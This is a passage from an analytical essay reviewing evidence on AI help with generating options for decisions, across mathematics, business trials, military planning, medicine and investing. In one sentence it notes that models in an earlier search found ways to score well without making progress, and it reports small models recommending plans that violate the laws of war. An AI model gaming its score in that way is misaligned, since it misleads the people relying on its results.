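Mathematical proofs can be scored much more reliably. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step of a formal proof, so a person only has to confirm that it proves the intended theorem. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) reported that in mid-May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than the best known, which most mathematicians had believed impossible.

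On October 6, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. The results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. One exception was a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spread out, cannot lie in a certain strip. The mathematician Frank Calegari commented that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with Claude, proved the hypothesis. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that he published a 17-million-line formal proof in Lean the same day.

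These were well-known problems that experts had worked on. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis as arguably the best-known open problem in mathematics. He or she also reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's results include 90 problems from a list of the top 500 in mathematics, though AI models drew up that list. OpenAI's model did not mainly look for counterexamples, which made up 21% of the 372 results.

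Some of the solutions used ideas that mathematicians already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found the trick and two papers that rely on it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought were extremely different. People can miss an option in the same way when the person who has the problem never meets the person who knows the method.

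The model failed on about nine in ten of the 4,000 problems, but this did little harm because the checker rejects failed proofs. If a person had to sort 4,000 attempted proofs, of which 370 were correct, and wrongly accepted one in ten of the others, she would end up with about 363 false proofs alongside the 370 true ones. Even in mathematics, people still do part of this checking. Only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof, and by October 10 the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14.

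The mathematical results show that models can find what experts have missed, but not how much of that success is due to the checker, because the models were also about two years newer than the one whose research ideas did badly when people carried them out. A blind comparison with late-2026 models might favour AI more strongly, even without a checker.

### Why most important decisions have no scorer

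A hospital board can't check its options automatically, as a computer can check a proof. Anyone who wanted to score Rothbury's care home as an option in early 2017 would have had to wait six years for it to open. They still wouldn't know how visiting nurses would have done, because the town got only the care home. Residents and commissioners could also look at the same result and disagree about whether shorter journeys were worth the money. And a bad plan for frail patients can injure them before anyone has measured its effects, whereas a false proof wastes some computing time.

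Software can check hundreds of suggestions and reject those that exceed the budget, break staffing rules or need more rooms than the building has. The options that remain may be feasible but still not worth choosing. Ranking them by a single number would be risky. A model searching for the plan with the highest bed occupancy might propose admitting people who would do better at home, much as the models in Si and colleagues' search found ways to score well without making progress.

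The nearest substitute is to try an option on a small scale. A board could send nurses to ten patients for three months and learn whether it can recruit staff, how long the journeys take and whether patients accept the visits. It would probably learn more from this than from a second panel of readers. But it could run only a few such trials, so it would still have to use the written proposals to choose which options to try.

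## Randomised trials of people listing options with AI help

Randomised trials measure what a person and a model produce together, whereas blind comparisons set one against the other. This matters because a person with an AI advisor may ignore its suggestions, copy them, or stop thinking once they appear. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so the groups start out alike on average and a difference in their lists is probably due to the model. Few such trials have asked people to list options for a decision, and none of the participants faced the consequences of their choices.

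### More options, less strategy

The trial closest to a board's situation comes from the business school INSEAD. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* reports on 305 MBA students. Kim, Lin and Wu (2024) describe the exercise in a plan they registered beforehand, *LLMs in Strategic Decision Making*. The students read a short case about a company with falling profits. They had to say what was causing the decline, list every strategic option open to the company, and mark the one they thought best.

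One group did all of this unaided. A second group had to find the causes alone but could use a language model to develop options. A third was told to use the model for both. The second and third groups both had the model when they listed options, so the difference between them shows the effect of AI help with problem formulation.

Students with AI help listed more options. Their lists had less strategic focus when the model also helped them formulate the problem, but not when it helped only with the later steps. INSEAD's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size. Judging by the registration, "strategic focus" probably refers to the number and share of strategic options, which the researchers planned to compare. Two coders who did not know which group a student was in were to label each option as strategic or operational. For a company with falling profits, leaving a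 market would presumably count as strategic and renegotiating with suppliers as operational.

The reported result doesn't show whether the number of strategic options fell or only their share. Suppose a student would list five options alone, three of them strategic, and nine with AI help throughout. If three of the nine are strategic, the share drops from 60% to 33%, but she still has as many strategic options to choose from. If only one is, the model's account of the problem has led her to leave out two. The result also doesn't establish that the lists got worse, because an operational fix may be the best option for a company whose strategy is sound.

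The researchers suggest that the model's description of the problem acts as an anchor and limits the later search for options. For example, a model asked why profits are falling might list ten separate causes, such as high costs, discounting and staff turnover. A student who looks for a way to fix each one may never ask whether the company should be in that business at all. Similarly, a commissioner at Rothbury who asked why the beds were empty might have got ten reasons and then a way of filling the beds for each.

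That explanation fits Gettys's findings on broad strategies and specific examples, but the researchers inferred it from their results, so the trial did not test it. Students who had already read a long list of causes may also have had less time or patience left for listing options. According to the registration, the researchers planned to record how long students took and their mental load at the end, which could help separate the two explanations.

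The researchers planned to include 336 students, 112 in each group, but the paper reports on about 9% fewer. This shortfall would matter mainly if more students dropped out of one group than another. The researchers had registered the share of strategic options as a primary outcome, so they did not invent the measure after seeing the data. But they registered about a dozen primary measures and predicted no direction for any of them. If AI had no effect on 12 independent measures, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

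Kim and colleagues also planned to record whether each student's favourite option was to continue the current strategy, expand or exit. INSEAD's summary doesn't report the result, so it is unclear whether AI changed the students' choices as well as their lists. The researchers planned to have other students rate the options' quality only if the budget allowed. The exercise was part of a class, and the students did not have to run the company afterwards. The class was scheduled for February 2024, so the AI model, which neither document names, is probably almost three years old now.

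The sensible lesson for a board is to write its own description of the problem before asking a model for one. The trial does not rule out that a board could benefit from asking a model for several rival descriptions and then listing options under each. In theory, a second description is more useful than a longer list of options under the first. However, *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (2025) reports an experiment in which models did not help people to restate problems, which is some evidence against expecting much from this approach.

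### General and specialised advisors

An advisor built for strategy might do better than an ordinary chatbot, which can narrow the search. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, tested one at Bocconi University in Milan. In December 2024 they recruited 976 managers through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each manager wrote and then revised a plan for a profitable technology start-up that would halve restaurant food waste within five years.

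A third of the managers revised their plans alone, and another third could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, through an ordinary chat window. The rest used Aristotle, a system also built on GPT-4o, which sent each request either to an assistant that proposed theories of how the business would create value or to one that explained and coached. Two experts scored every plan before and after revision without knowing which group it came from.

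| Change compared with revising alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' quality rating, out of 5 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| Experts' estimate of the chance of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Manager's own estimate of the chance of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |

Aristotle made managers more optimistic about plans that the experts thought were no better. The effect was largest among the 113 participants with PhDs, whose own estimates rose 8.4 points more than those of PhDs who worked alone. Many participants gave the advisors little chance to help. Of those who used one, 39% sent a single message, and about a third of first messages asked the AI to do the whole task.

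Aristotle did raise the experts' ratings by 0.42 points for the 184 managers with at least ten years' managerial experience. *Beyond Black Boxes* says that these managers improved without becoming overconfident, but their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.23 for all Aristotle users. The ratings improvement also comes from one subgroup split three ways, so the researchers would need to repeat the result before anyone chose an advisor based on it.

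Even the average gain from GPT-4o is less settled than it looks in the table. In an abstract in the university's repository, Camuffo and colleagues say that neither advisor improved the plans, but the journal article reports the gain shown here. Two language models also scored the plans, and by their scores the gain from GPT-4o was smaller, at 0.10 points. The managers had some reason to try, since the best third earned double pay, but none of them had to start the business.

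The main limitation for option generation is that each manager worked on one plan, so the trial measured how much an option improved, not the length or variety of a list. Camuffo (2025) registered a later trial, *A Design Centric View of AI Enhanced Decision Making*, that comes closer to measuring a list of options. Its 12 groups differ in the AI they get (none, OpenAI's o3-mini or a specialised system), the difficulty of the problem (easy or hard) and the number of theories they may enter (one or several). The registry marks the trial as completed in April 2025, but the entry was last updated that month and contains no results. The specialised system can also write theories automatically, so a higher count among its users would partly reflect the software's output rather than their own thinking.

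### Teaching people to think or giving them a model

Another team from Bocconi, working with OpenAI, did count ideas. For *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) had 1,053 first-year students each write up to 180 words of advice in November 2025 on the real problem of how to make a university's alumni more aware of its merchandise shop and more likely to use it. Some students could use GPT-4o, some first played a short training game about causal reasoning, some did both and some did neither. The game taught students to spell out a chain of causes, explain why each link should hold, and say what would prove it wrong.

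GPT-4o increased the number of ideas in each answer by more than half a standard deviation. It also raised the average score from raters by 0.86 points, from 2.09 on a five-point scale. About half of that gain remained after the researchers adjusted for the number of ideas, the logic and the writing style, so better writing doesn't explain all of it. The causal training had no effect on the scores but made the ideas more varied, both within each student's answer and between students.

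One reason the training did not help is that the raters tended to give lower scores to answers that differed more from everyone else's. The raters were master's students using a marketing rubric that rewarded the standard recommendations GPT-4o is good at producing. A board that scores proposals against a fixed list of criteria could make the same mistake and discard the options that widen its choice.

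Students' main ideas differed from one another about as much with GPT-4o as without it. This is surprising, given how much models repeat themselves. The result is also imprecise, because Asirvatham and colleagues assigned whole classes to each condition, and three of the four groups contained only three classes. The students had attended the same introductory course and may have had similar ideas to begin with, which would leave little variety for a model to remove. Four of the 12 researchers, including Asirvatham, were current or former employees or contractors of OpenAI, which has an interest in the outcome. The students did the exercise in 45 minutes of class time and were not running a real shop.

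### A colleague or a model

Managers seldom make important decisions alone, so it is useful to know whether a model can do what a colleague does. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in *Organization Science* in 2026, describes a trial with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. They spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as new products or packaging. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs made up of a research specialist and a commercial specialist. About half of the individuals and half of the pairs could use a tool based on GPT-4.

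On average, three or more experts scored each solution without knowing how its creators had worked. The table gives each group's average quality, in standard deviations above the average for individuals without AI, and the share of its solutions that ranked in the top tenth.

| Who worked on the problem | Quality | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
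| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

A person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. A board already has several members, so the comparison between pairs is more relevant to it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, which could easily be due to chance. Their larger share of top solutions could also be due to chance. Such a small gain is roughly what theory predicts, since an extra source of ideas is worth less to people who already have good ones.

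The trial also tested whether specialists could propose ideas outside their own field. Experts rated each solution from 1 to 7 for how technical it was. Without AI, research staff who worked alone tended to propose technical solutions, and commercial staff who worked alone tended to propose market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, and solutions of either kind were rated about equally good. Solutions from pairs working without AI clustered at the technical and commercial ends of the scale, perhaps because one partner dominated. With AI, more of the pairs' solutions fell in between.

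So each specialist's range widened, while the two professions became more alike. It is unclear how much of the widening came from the specialists' own thinking, because many submitted text in which over three quarters of the sentences came almost word for word from the AI. This matters if a company relies on its research staff to notice when a commercial idea won't work technically, though it may not if the company only wants a good proposal.

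Everyone had to write exactly five initial ideas before choosing one to develop, so the trial can't show whether AI helps people list more options. Pairs without AI picked their own best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people using AI. A random pick would be right 20% of the time. The ideas that AI users chose were still better, because their five ideas were better on average. The researchers suggest that the model's agreeable replies may have weakened people's judgement, or that people understand an idea less well when they didn't think of it themselves.

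Two features of the trial may have exaggerated the benefit. Staff with AI received an hour of training in how to prompt it, so the results combine the effects of the tool and the training. Their solutions were also more than twice as long (about 890 words for individuals with AI, compared with 380 for those without), and experts may have given some credit for length.

This trial had the highest stakes of them all. The best proposals went to the heads of the business units, and some were good enough to enter the company's development pipeline. But participants were rewarded for impressing senior colleagues that summer, and the trial did not follow any product to market.

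### Brainstorming with a person or a chatbot

Brainstorming trials have almost no stakes, but they measure variety more directly. Clin Lai, Roger Beaty and two colleagues compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with a chatbot. Partners took turns suggesting uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork, and wrote stories together (McAuliffe, 2026, *Q&A*, a Penn State interview with Lai and Beaty).

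Pairs of people listed roughly 10 uses for each object, while human–AI pairs listed roughly 12. The AI's ideas were about four times as long as people's, at 13 words instead of three, which made the human–AI pairs look more original. That advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas differed more from one another, and the gap grew as the task went on.

People thought of more varied uses when their partner was human than when it was an AI. Long answers share more ordinary words, which could distort a measure of variety, but the difference remained when the researchers looked only at people's own suggestions. Lai tentatively suggests that people were less engaged when working with the AI. McAuliffe doesn't name the model. As reported, the trial compares a chatbot with a human partner, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse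 alone.

For their 2024 paper *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity But Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had about 300 people each write an eight-sentence story. Some had no help, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Readers rated the stories from the last group 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than those written without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. However, stories by writers who were offered one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to one another than stories by people working alone.

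Another set of experiments led to a dispute over the same distinction. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity* (2024), Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung asked people for creative answers to everyday problems, such as choosing a gift for a teenager or making a toy from a few household objects. Judges rated the ideas of people who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, as more creative than those of people who used Google or no technology. The advantage was greater for modest improvements than for radically new ideas.

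Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed Lee and Chung's data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025). They measured how much the ideas in each group differed from one another, whereas Lee and Chung had looked at how creative each idea was. In 37 of 45 comparisons, the ideas from people using ChatGPT were significantly less diverse. In the toy task, nine people who had never met gave their toy the same name, Build-a-Breeze Castle.

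Both analyses can be right. A judge who reads about one Build-a-Breeze Castle may well find it creative, and the idea is no worse because eight other people also had it. But someone who collects all nine responses gets only one idea.

### What each group was compared with

Many of the apparent conflicts between these trials arise because they compared AI users with different groups. AI users usually produce more ideas, or better-rated ones, than people working alone. Lee and Chung found that AI users also did better than people using a search engine, but search engines now write AI answers of their own, so that comparison is dated. Compared with people who had a human partner, AI users did about as well on quality in the Procter & Gamble trial and worse on variety in the Penn State trial.

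| Trial | Model | Compared with | One person's or pair's work | Everyone's work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus* | Not named, probably early 2024 | Working alone | More options, less strategic if AI helped formulate the problem | No result reported |
| *Beyond Black Boxes* | GPT-4o | Working alone | Slightly better plans with ordinary chat | No result reported |
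| Asirvatham and colleagues | GPT-4o | Working alone | More ideas, higher scores | No clear change |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | GPT-4 | Working alone or with a colleague | Better than one person, similar to two | Professions became more alike |
| Lai, Beaty and colleagues | Not named | Working with a person | Slightly more ideas, less varied | Less varied |
| Doshi and Hauser | GPT-4 | Working alone | Higher ratings | Less varied |
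| Lee and Chung | GPT-3.5 | Working alone or with Google | Higher ratings | Less varied, on reanalysis |

No named model in the table is newer than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Current models would probably raise the quality of one person's list further, but they still tend to give different users the same answers, so there is less reason to expect the last column to improve.

### One list or everyone's

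Each person's list can grow while the total number of different options across all the lists shrinks. Suppose ten hospital boards each list four options for an underused ward. Two are obvious and appear on every list, and the other two are unique to each board. Together the boards have 2 + 10 × 2 = 22 different options. Now suppose the boards all use the same model and each lists eight options. Seven come from the model and are the same for every board, and one is unique to each board. Each list has doubled in length, but the total has fallen to 7 + 10 = 17 different options.

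The pool shrinks in this example because each board gave up one of its own ideas. If the boards had kept both of their own ideas and added the model's seven, which include the two obvious ones, the pool would have grown to 27. This is a reason to measure what people drop when they use a model as well as what they gain, and to ask whether they should write their own lists first.

A fall in collective diversity is no reason for a single government or board to avoid using a model, because only its own list of options matters to its decision. Residents of Rothbury would not have been worse off if a town in Devon had considered the same care home. If a model suggests something better than anything the commissioners had thought of, they benefit even if every other commissioner in the country gets the same suggestion.

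The pool of ideas matters to a single board when the board draws on several people. A chair who asks six colleagues for ideas expects six different lists, but if all six ask the same chatbot, she may get lists that differ mostly in wording. Worse, she may take their agreement on an option as a sign that it is good. She could ask some of them to work without AI, or give each a different description of the problem.

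When many organisations decide at once, choosing the same option can hurt them even if each one's list of options has improved. Firms that launch the same product compete for the same customers, so the best option for one firm alone is no longer the best when all of them choose it. Hospital boards don't compete in this way, but they can learn from one another's results. If ten boards each try a different option with a 30% chance of working, and the outcomes are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one works and the others can copy it. That chance falls to 30% if all ten try the same option and it works either everywhere or nowhere.

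The expected number of successes in the first round is three either way, so no individual board has a reason to pick a less popular option to help the others. A national health service or an investor with many companies does, because it gains from the variety. It could assign different options to different boards, much as *Artificial Wasteland* got copies of one model to spread out by giving each a private source of randomness.

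## Evidence from military planning, medicine, boardrooms and investing

Randomised trials of option listing have mostly used classroom exercises or invented business problems, but some groups have tried AI help in settings closer to a real decision. Air force officers have used it to draw up battle plans under time pressure, doctors have used it on difficult cases, and a shoe company's managers used it in meetings about closing their factory. Private investors ask it what to do with their savings.

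### Battle plans in Las Vegas

Military planners call an option a course of action. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), on using AI to help with courses of action. In each experiment, software teams, mostly from private companies, took two weeks or less to build planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force did not name the companies or specify which tools used language models.

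| Round | Task | People without AI | Software, or people using it | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | Accuracy on par with people's, but some options unworkable |
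| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draw up full courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

According to Henley's (2025) official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, battle managers in the first round went through a simulated combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Because the unaided run always came first, practice may account for some of the improvement.

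Accounts of the second round differ on how many more options the software generated than people did. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports 30 times as many. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. But Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the project, told reporters that the software generated ten options and people three, or only about three times as many.

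Either way, the number of options is a poor measure of their variety. If 15 aircraft can each carry four kinds of weapon and approach from five directions, a program can list 300 ways to strike one target. The list would still omit jamming the target's radar or leaving the target alone, even if one of those were the better choice.

Some of the options would also have failed. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. Such mistakes are hard to spot because the plan looks normal to anyone who doesn't know both the weapon and the forecast. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Department of War reports that a single adjustment would have raised that to above 90%.

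Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the third round, 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Colonel John Ohlund, the project's director, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) why this gap overstates the tool's advantage. The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training, such as protecting a disabled ship, and an hour to solve them under pressure. One participant was a junior airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing, and people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use.

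The comparison is also between the best of several tools and typical human performance. The top score among seven teams is probably partly due to luck, an effect known as the optimizer's curse, and the same tool might do less well on new problems. Neither account states how many plans the percentages are based on or who judged them.

A low share of viable plans matters less if people can tell which ones are viable. If a human team listed three plans, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, it would have at least one viable plan 86% of the time. The 97% figure is most valuable to a commander who has no time to check the plans.

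Each of the three rounds set a different task, so although the tools went from parity with people to twice their success rate in five months, the gap may have grown because the last task was harder for people. The tools may also still have the weakness Claude described. Henley reports that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. It is unclear whether the tools in the third round would have accounted for the clouds.

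Reports on later rounds are positive but contain little data. In May 2026 the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed up to an hour for one assignment and could do five or six in that time with the software. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that analysis was still under way but that early trends resembled the previous results. Henley's report on the July 2026 round, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for the number of options or the share judged viable. In it, Ohlund says the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which would make them a better test of option generation.

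Ohlund thought none of the tools in the third round were ready for planning staffs to use. Generating courses of action is also only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's scheme for producing a plan that a force can carry out.

### Language models that draft courses of action

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) built a planning assistant on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They gave it extracts from military doctrine, a description of the mission and the positions of both forces. It offered several named plans, and the user could choose one and ask for changes. They then simulated the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II.

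Goecks and Waytowich report that the assistant produced sound plans faster than a human expert or software trained by reinforcement learning. They tested it on one scenario, in which the mission was to cross a river by any of four bridges and take an objective on the far side, against an enemy that mostly held fixed positions. The game awarded ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and deducted ten for each friendly unit lost. A plan that traded one unit for one therefore scored no worse than a plan that avoided the fight. The score also applies to one plan at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the assistant's plans differed in any important way.

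Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *WARBENCH* that rewarding enemy casualties or captured ground encourages wars of attrition. They gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and scored each recommendation for both tactics and compliance with the laws of war. The large commercial models mostly complied, but small models that could run on portable equipment broke the law in up to about 70% of cases. Models that reasoned in writing before answering broke it less often. These violations are a reason to screen a model's options for legality separately, since an illegal plan can still score well on tactics.

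The most recent evidence concerns the step before anyone drafts an option. US military doctrine calls this step mission analysis, in which a staff reads the orders and intelligence to work out what the problem is, which limits apply and what the commander still needs to know. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on ten fictional crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. Planning experts had written 1,257 requirements for a good analysis. In one crisis, American forces must protect Cuban civilians while other planners prepare for possible regime change. A good analysis had to notice that mixing the two would make the protection look like a pretext for invasion.

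The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the requirements right. Results depended heavily on how much the model had to work out for itself.

| Where the answer was | Share of required points the models included |
|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 58% |
| Spread over several documents | 49% |
| In no document, so the model had to infer it | 33% |

Outright omissions accounted for 60% of the missed points, and incorrect statements for under 2%. The models were particularly weak on what the commander would need to know before deciding (31%) and on the decisions that lay ahead (38%). The analyses were limited to 3,000 words, but those under the limit had the same weaknesses.

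These omissions matter because a staff that overlooks an approaching decision won't prepare options for it. They are also hard to notice. A reader can find a false statement by checking it, but has to know the subject well to see that a fluent analysis is missing something.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have people write analyses under the same conditions, so 62% could be better or worse than an ordinary staff would manage. People also leave out a lot, as Gettys's students and Keeney's executives did. A model judged the analyses, and its agreement with expert planners was only moderate, about the same as their agreement with one another. The study is still useful because it shows that even models from 2026 missed many points an expert would expect.

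### Lists of possible diagnoses

Medicine has the best randomised evidence on whether AI helps professionals include the right item on a list, but the items are diagnoses. A diagnosis is a hypothesis about what is wrong with the patient, whereas an option is something the doctor could do. Listing diagnoses is therefore closer to problem formulation than to option generation. It still affects which options are considered, because a doctor who never thinks of tuberculosis won't consider the drugs that treat it.

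*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, Nature, 2025) used 302 difficult case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine. Two of the study's twenty doctors worked on each case. Each doctor first listed possible diagnoses unaided. One then revised their list with search engines and standard references. The other could also use a Google model that the researchers had adapted for diagnosis and first described in 2023.

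| Who made the list | Right diagnosis among the first ten |
|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 36.1% |
| Doctors with search and references | 44.4% |
| Doctors with the model as well | 51.7% |
| The model alone | 59.1% |

The 7.3-point gap between the two assisted groups is the fair measure of what the model added, because doctors already have search engines. The model also did better alone than with a doctor. A doctor could have matched it by copying its list, so some doctors probably dismissed right answers it had offered as unlikely, or never asked the question that would have produced them.

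Case reports in that journal tend to be medical puzzles, which doctors publish because the answer is surprising. Ordinary clinics mostly see common illnesses, and a list of rare ones could lead to needless tests. The study did not measure this risk, because its scoring did not penalize wrong diagnoses further down the list.

Goh and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only their usual references, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had prepared, scored 16 points higher than the doctors with only references. The scores covered reasoning and next steps as well as lists of possible diagnoses, so the result is hard to compare directly with McDuff's.

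*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, had 70 doctors use a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment. Doctors who used it first scored 85%, those who used it second scored 82%, and those with ordinary references scored 75%. A three-point difference among so few doctors doesn't settle which order is better, but the results suggest that order matters less than whether doctors engage with the model's answer at all, at least when the case has a right answer.

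### From diagnosis to treatment

Studies of treatment decisions bear more directly on whether AI widens the options considered. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors five cases and asked them to decide what to do next, such as which tests or treatments to offer and what to discuss with the patient. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with ordinary references, and spent about two minutes longer on each case. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it.

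Experts wrote the scoring guide in advance, so an unusual treatment they hadn't thought of scored no points. The extra time may also have helped, since doctors who spend longer on a case may think of more options even without new information. Treatment is harder to score than diagnosis because patients want different things, and a model's own priorities can affect the choice.

The setting with the most at stake was a group of 15 clinics in Nairobi. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without a tool built on GPT-4o across 39,849 visits. The tool checked clinicians' notes during the visit and alerted them to likely problems. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they had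 recovered did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, worked on the study with the company that runs the clinics.

The clinicians were treating real patients, but the tool mostly caught departures from accepted practice. Catching them reduces harm by prompting clinicians to consider a known treatment they had missed. This is weaker evidence that a model can suggest something the medical profession has not considered.

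### A shoe company's executive meetings

Evidence from boardrooms is much thinner. The best-documented case is Giesswein, an Austrian family company that sells wool sneakers and has revenue of about $85 million. *When AI Gets a Board Seat* (Stadler and Reeves, Harvard Business Review, 2025) describes a year of bringing ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, into the executive team's meetings, starting in October 2023. During that time, the company decided to outsource all its production, turn its Austrian factory into a logistics hub, sell a sewing factory in Slovakia and enter the American market.

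Researchers tried three ways of using ChatGPT. Before some meetings, they gave it the agenda and asked what the team should discuss. During others, they wrote prompts in response to the conversation. After others, they asked it the executives' remaining questions. After each attempt, they interviewed the two brothers who run the company.

When the researchers gave ChatGPT the agenda or the executives' questions as they were, the executives found its answers commonplace. They found it valuable when someone with experience in strategy guided it. Its long lists prompted the team to consider options they might have missed, but Stadler and Reeves think the main benefit came from interrupting the meeting. The executives had worked together for decades and could nearly finish each other's sentences, so a clumsy pause made them think again.

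One example suggests that the lists may have been limited. The Austrian factory was underused, so the researchers asked ChatGPT what else the company could make from the same material. Its suggestions included woollen blankets, which the executives had already discussed. The article doesn't identify any option that ChatGPT raised first and the company later adopted.

The team also came to trust the lists too much. Before an important announcement, ChatGPT listed many matters to deal with but omitted the legal implications. The executives might normally have raised these themselves, but they didn't, and they had to sort out the problem afterwards. Stadler and Reeves call this the "completeness illusion". Gettys's students made a similar mistake about their own lists. A long list from a machine probably makes the mistake more likely, because a reader who sees twenty items assumes the list is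 thorough.

The Giesswein case can't establish that ChatGPT improved any decision. The case had no comparison company working without ChatGPT, and the evidence of benefit is what two brothers told the researchers who set up the experiment. Those researchers also steered the tool in the sessions that went best. A strategy adviser who asked awkward questions without AI might have slowed the conversation just as usefully. Reeves chairs a research institute at Boston Consulting Group, which sells strategic advice, so he has some interest in the conclusion that the tool needs a skilled human operator. The article also covers too short a period to show whether outsourcing was a good idea.

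The case is still useful because the brothers were making real decisions and would have to live with the results. A better record would have listed each option as it came up, who or what suggested it, and whether it survived to the final choice. Such a record could have shown which steps the tool affected, even at a single company. A hospital board could keep one in its minutes with almost no extra work.

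### When a narrower choice is better

In one investing study, advice seemed to work by narrowing what people chose. Baldinger found in the November 2026 study that users of an AI assistant moved 7.6 percentage points towards index funds, which hold shares in every company on a list such as the 500 largest in America. On average, the return they lost to poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points. If that is an annual figure, it is worth £430 a year on savings of £100,000.

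An index fund helps because the fortunes of individual companies partly cancel out. Suppose every share has a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of σ, and any two shares have a correlation of ρ. A portfolio then has a variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ) · H)

where H is the sum of the squared fractions held in each share. H is 1 for a single share, 0.2 for five equal holdings and nearly 0 for a large index fund. If σ is 30% and ρ is 0.3, five shares have a volatility of 19.9%, compared with 16.4% for the index.

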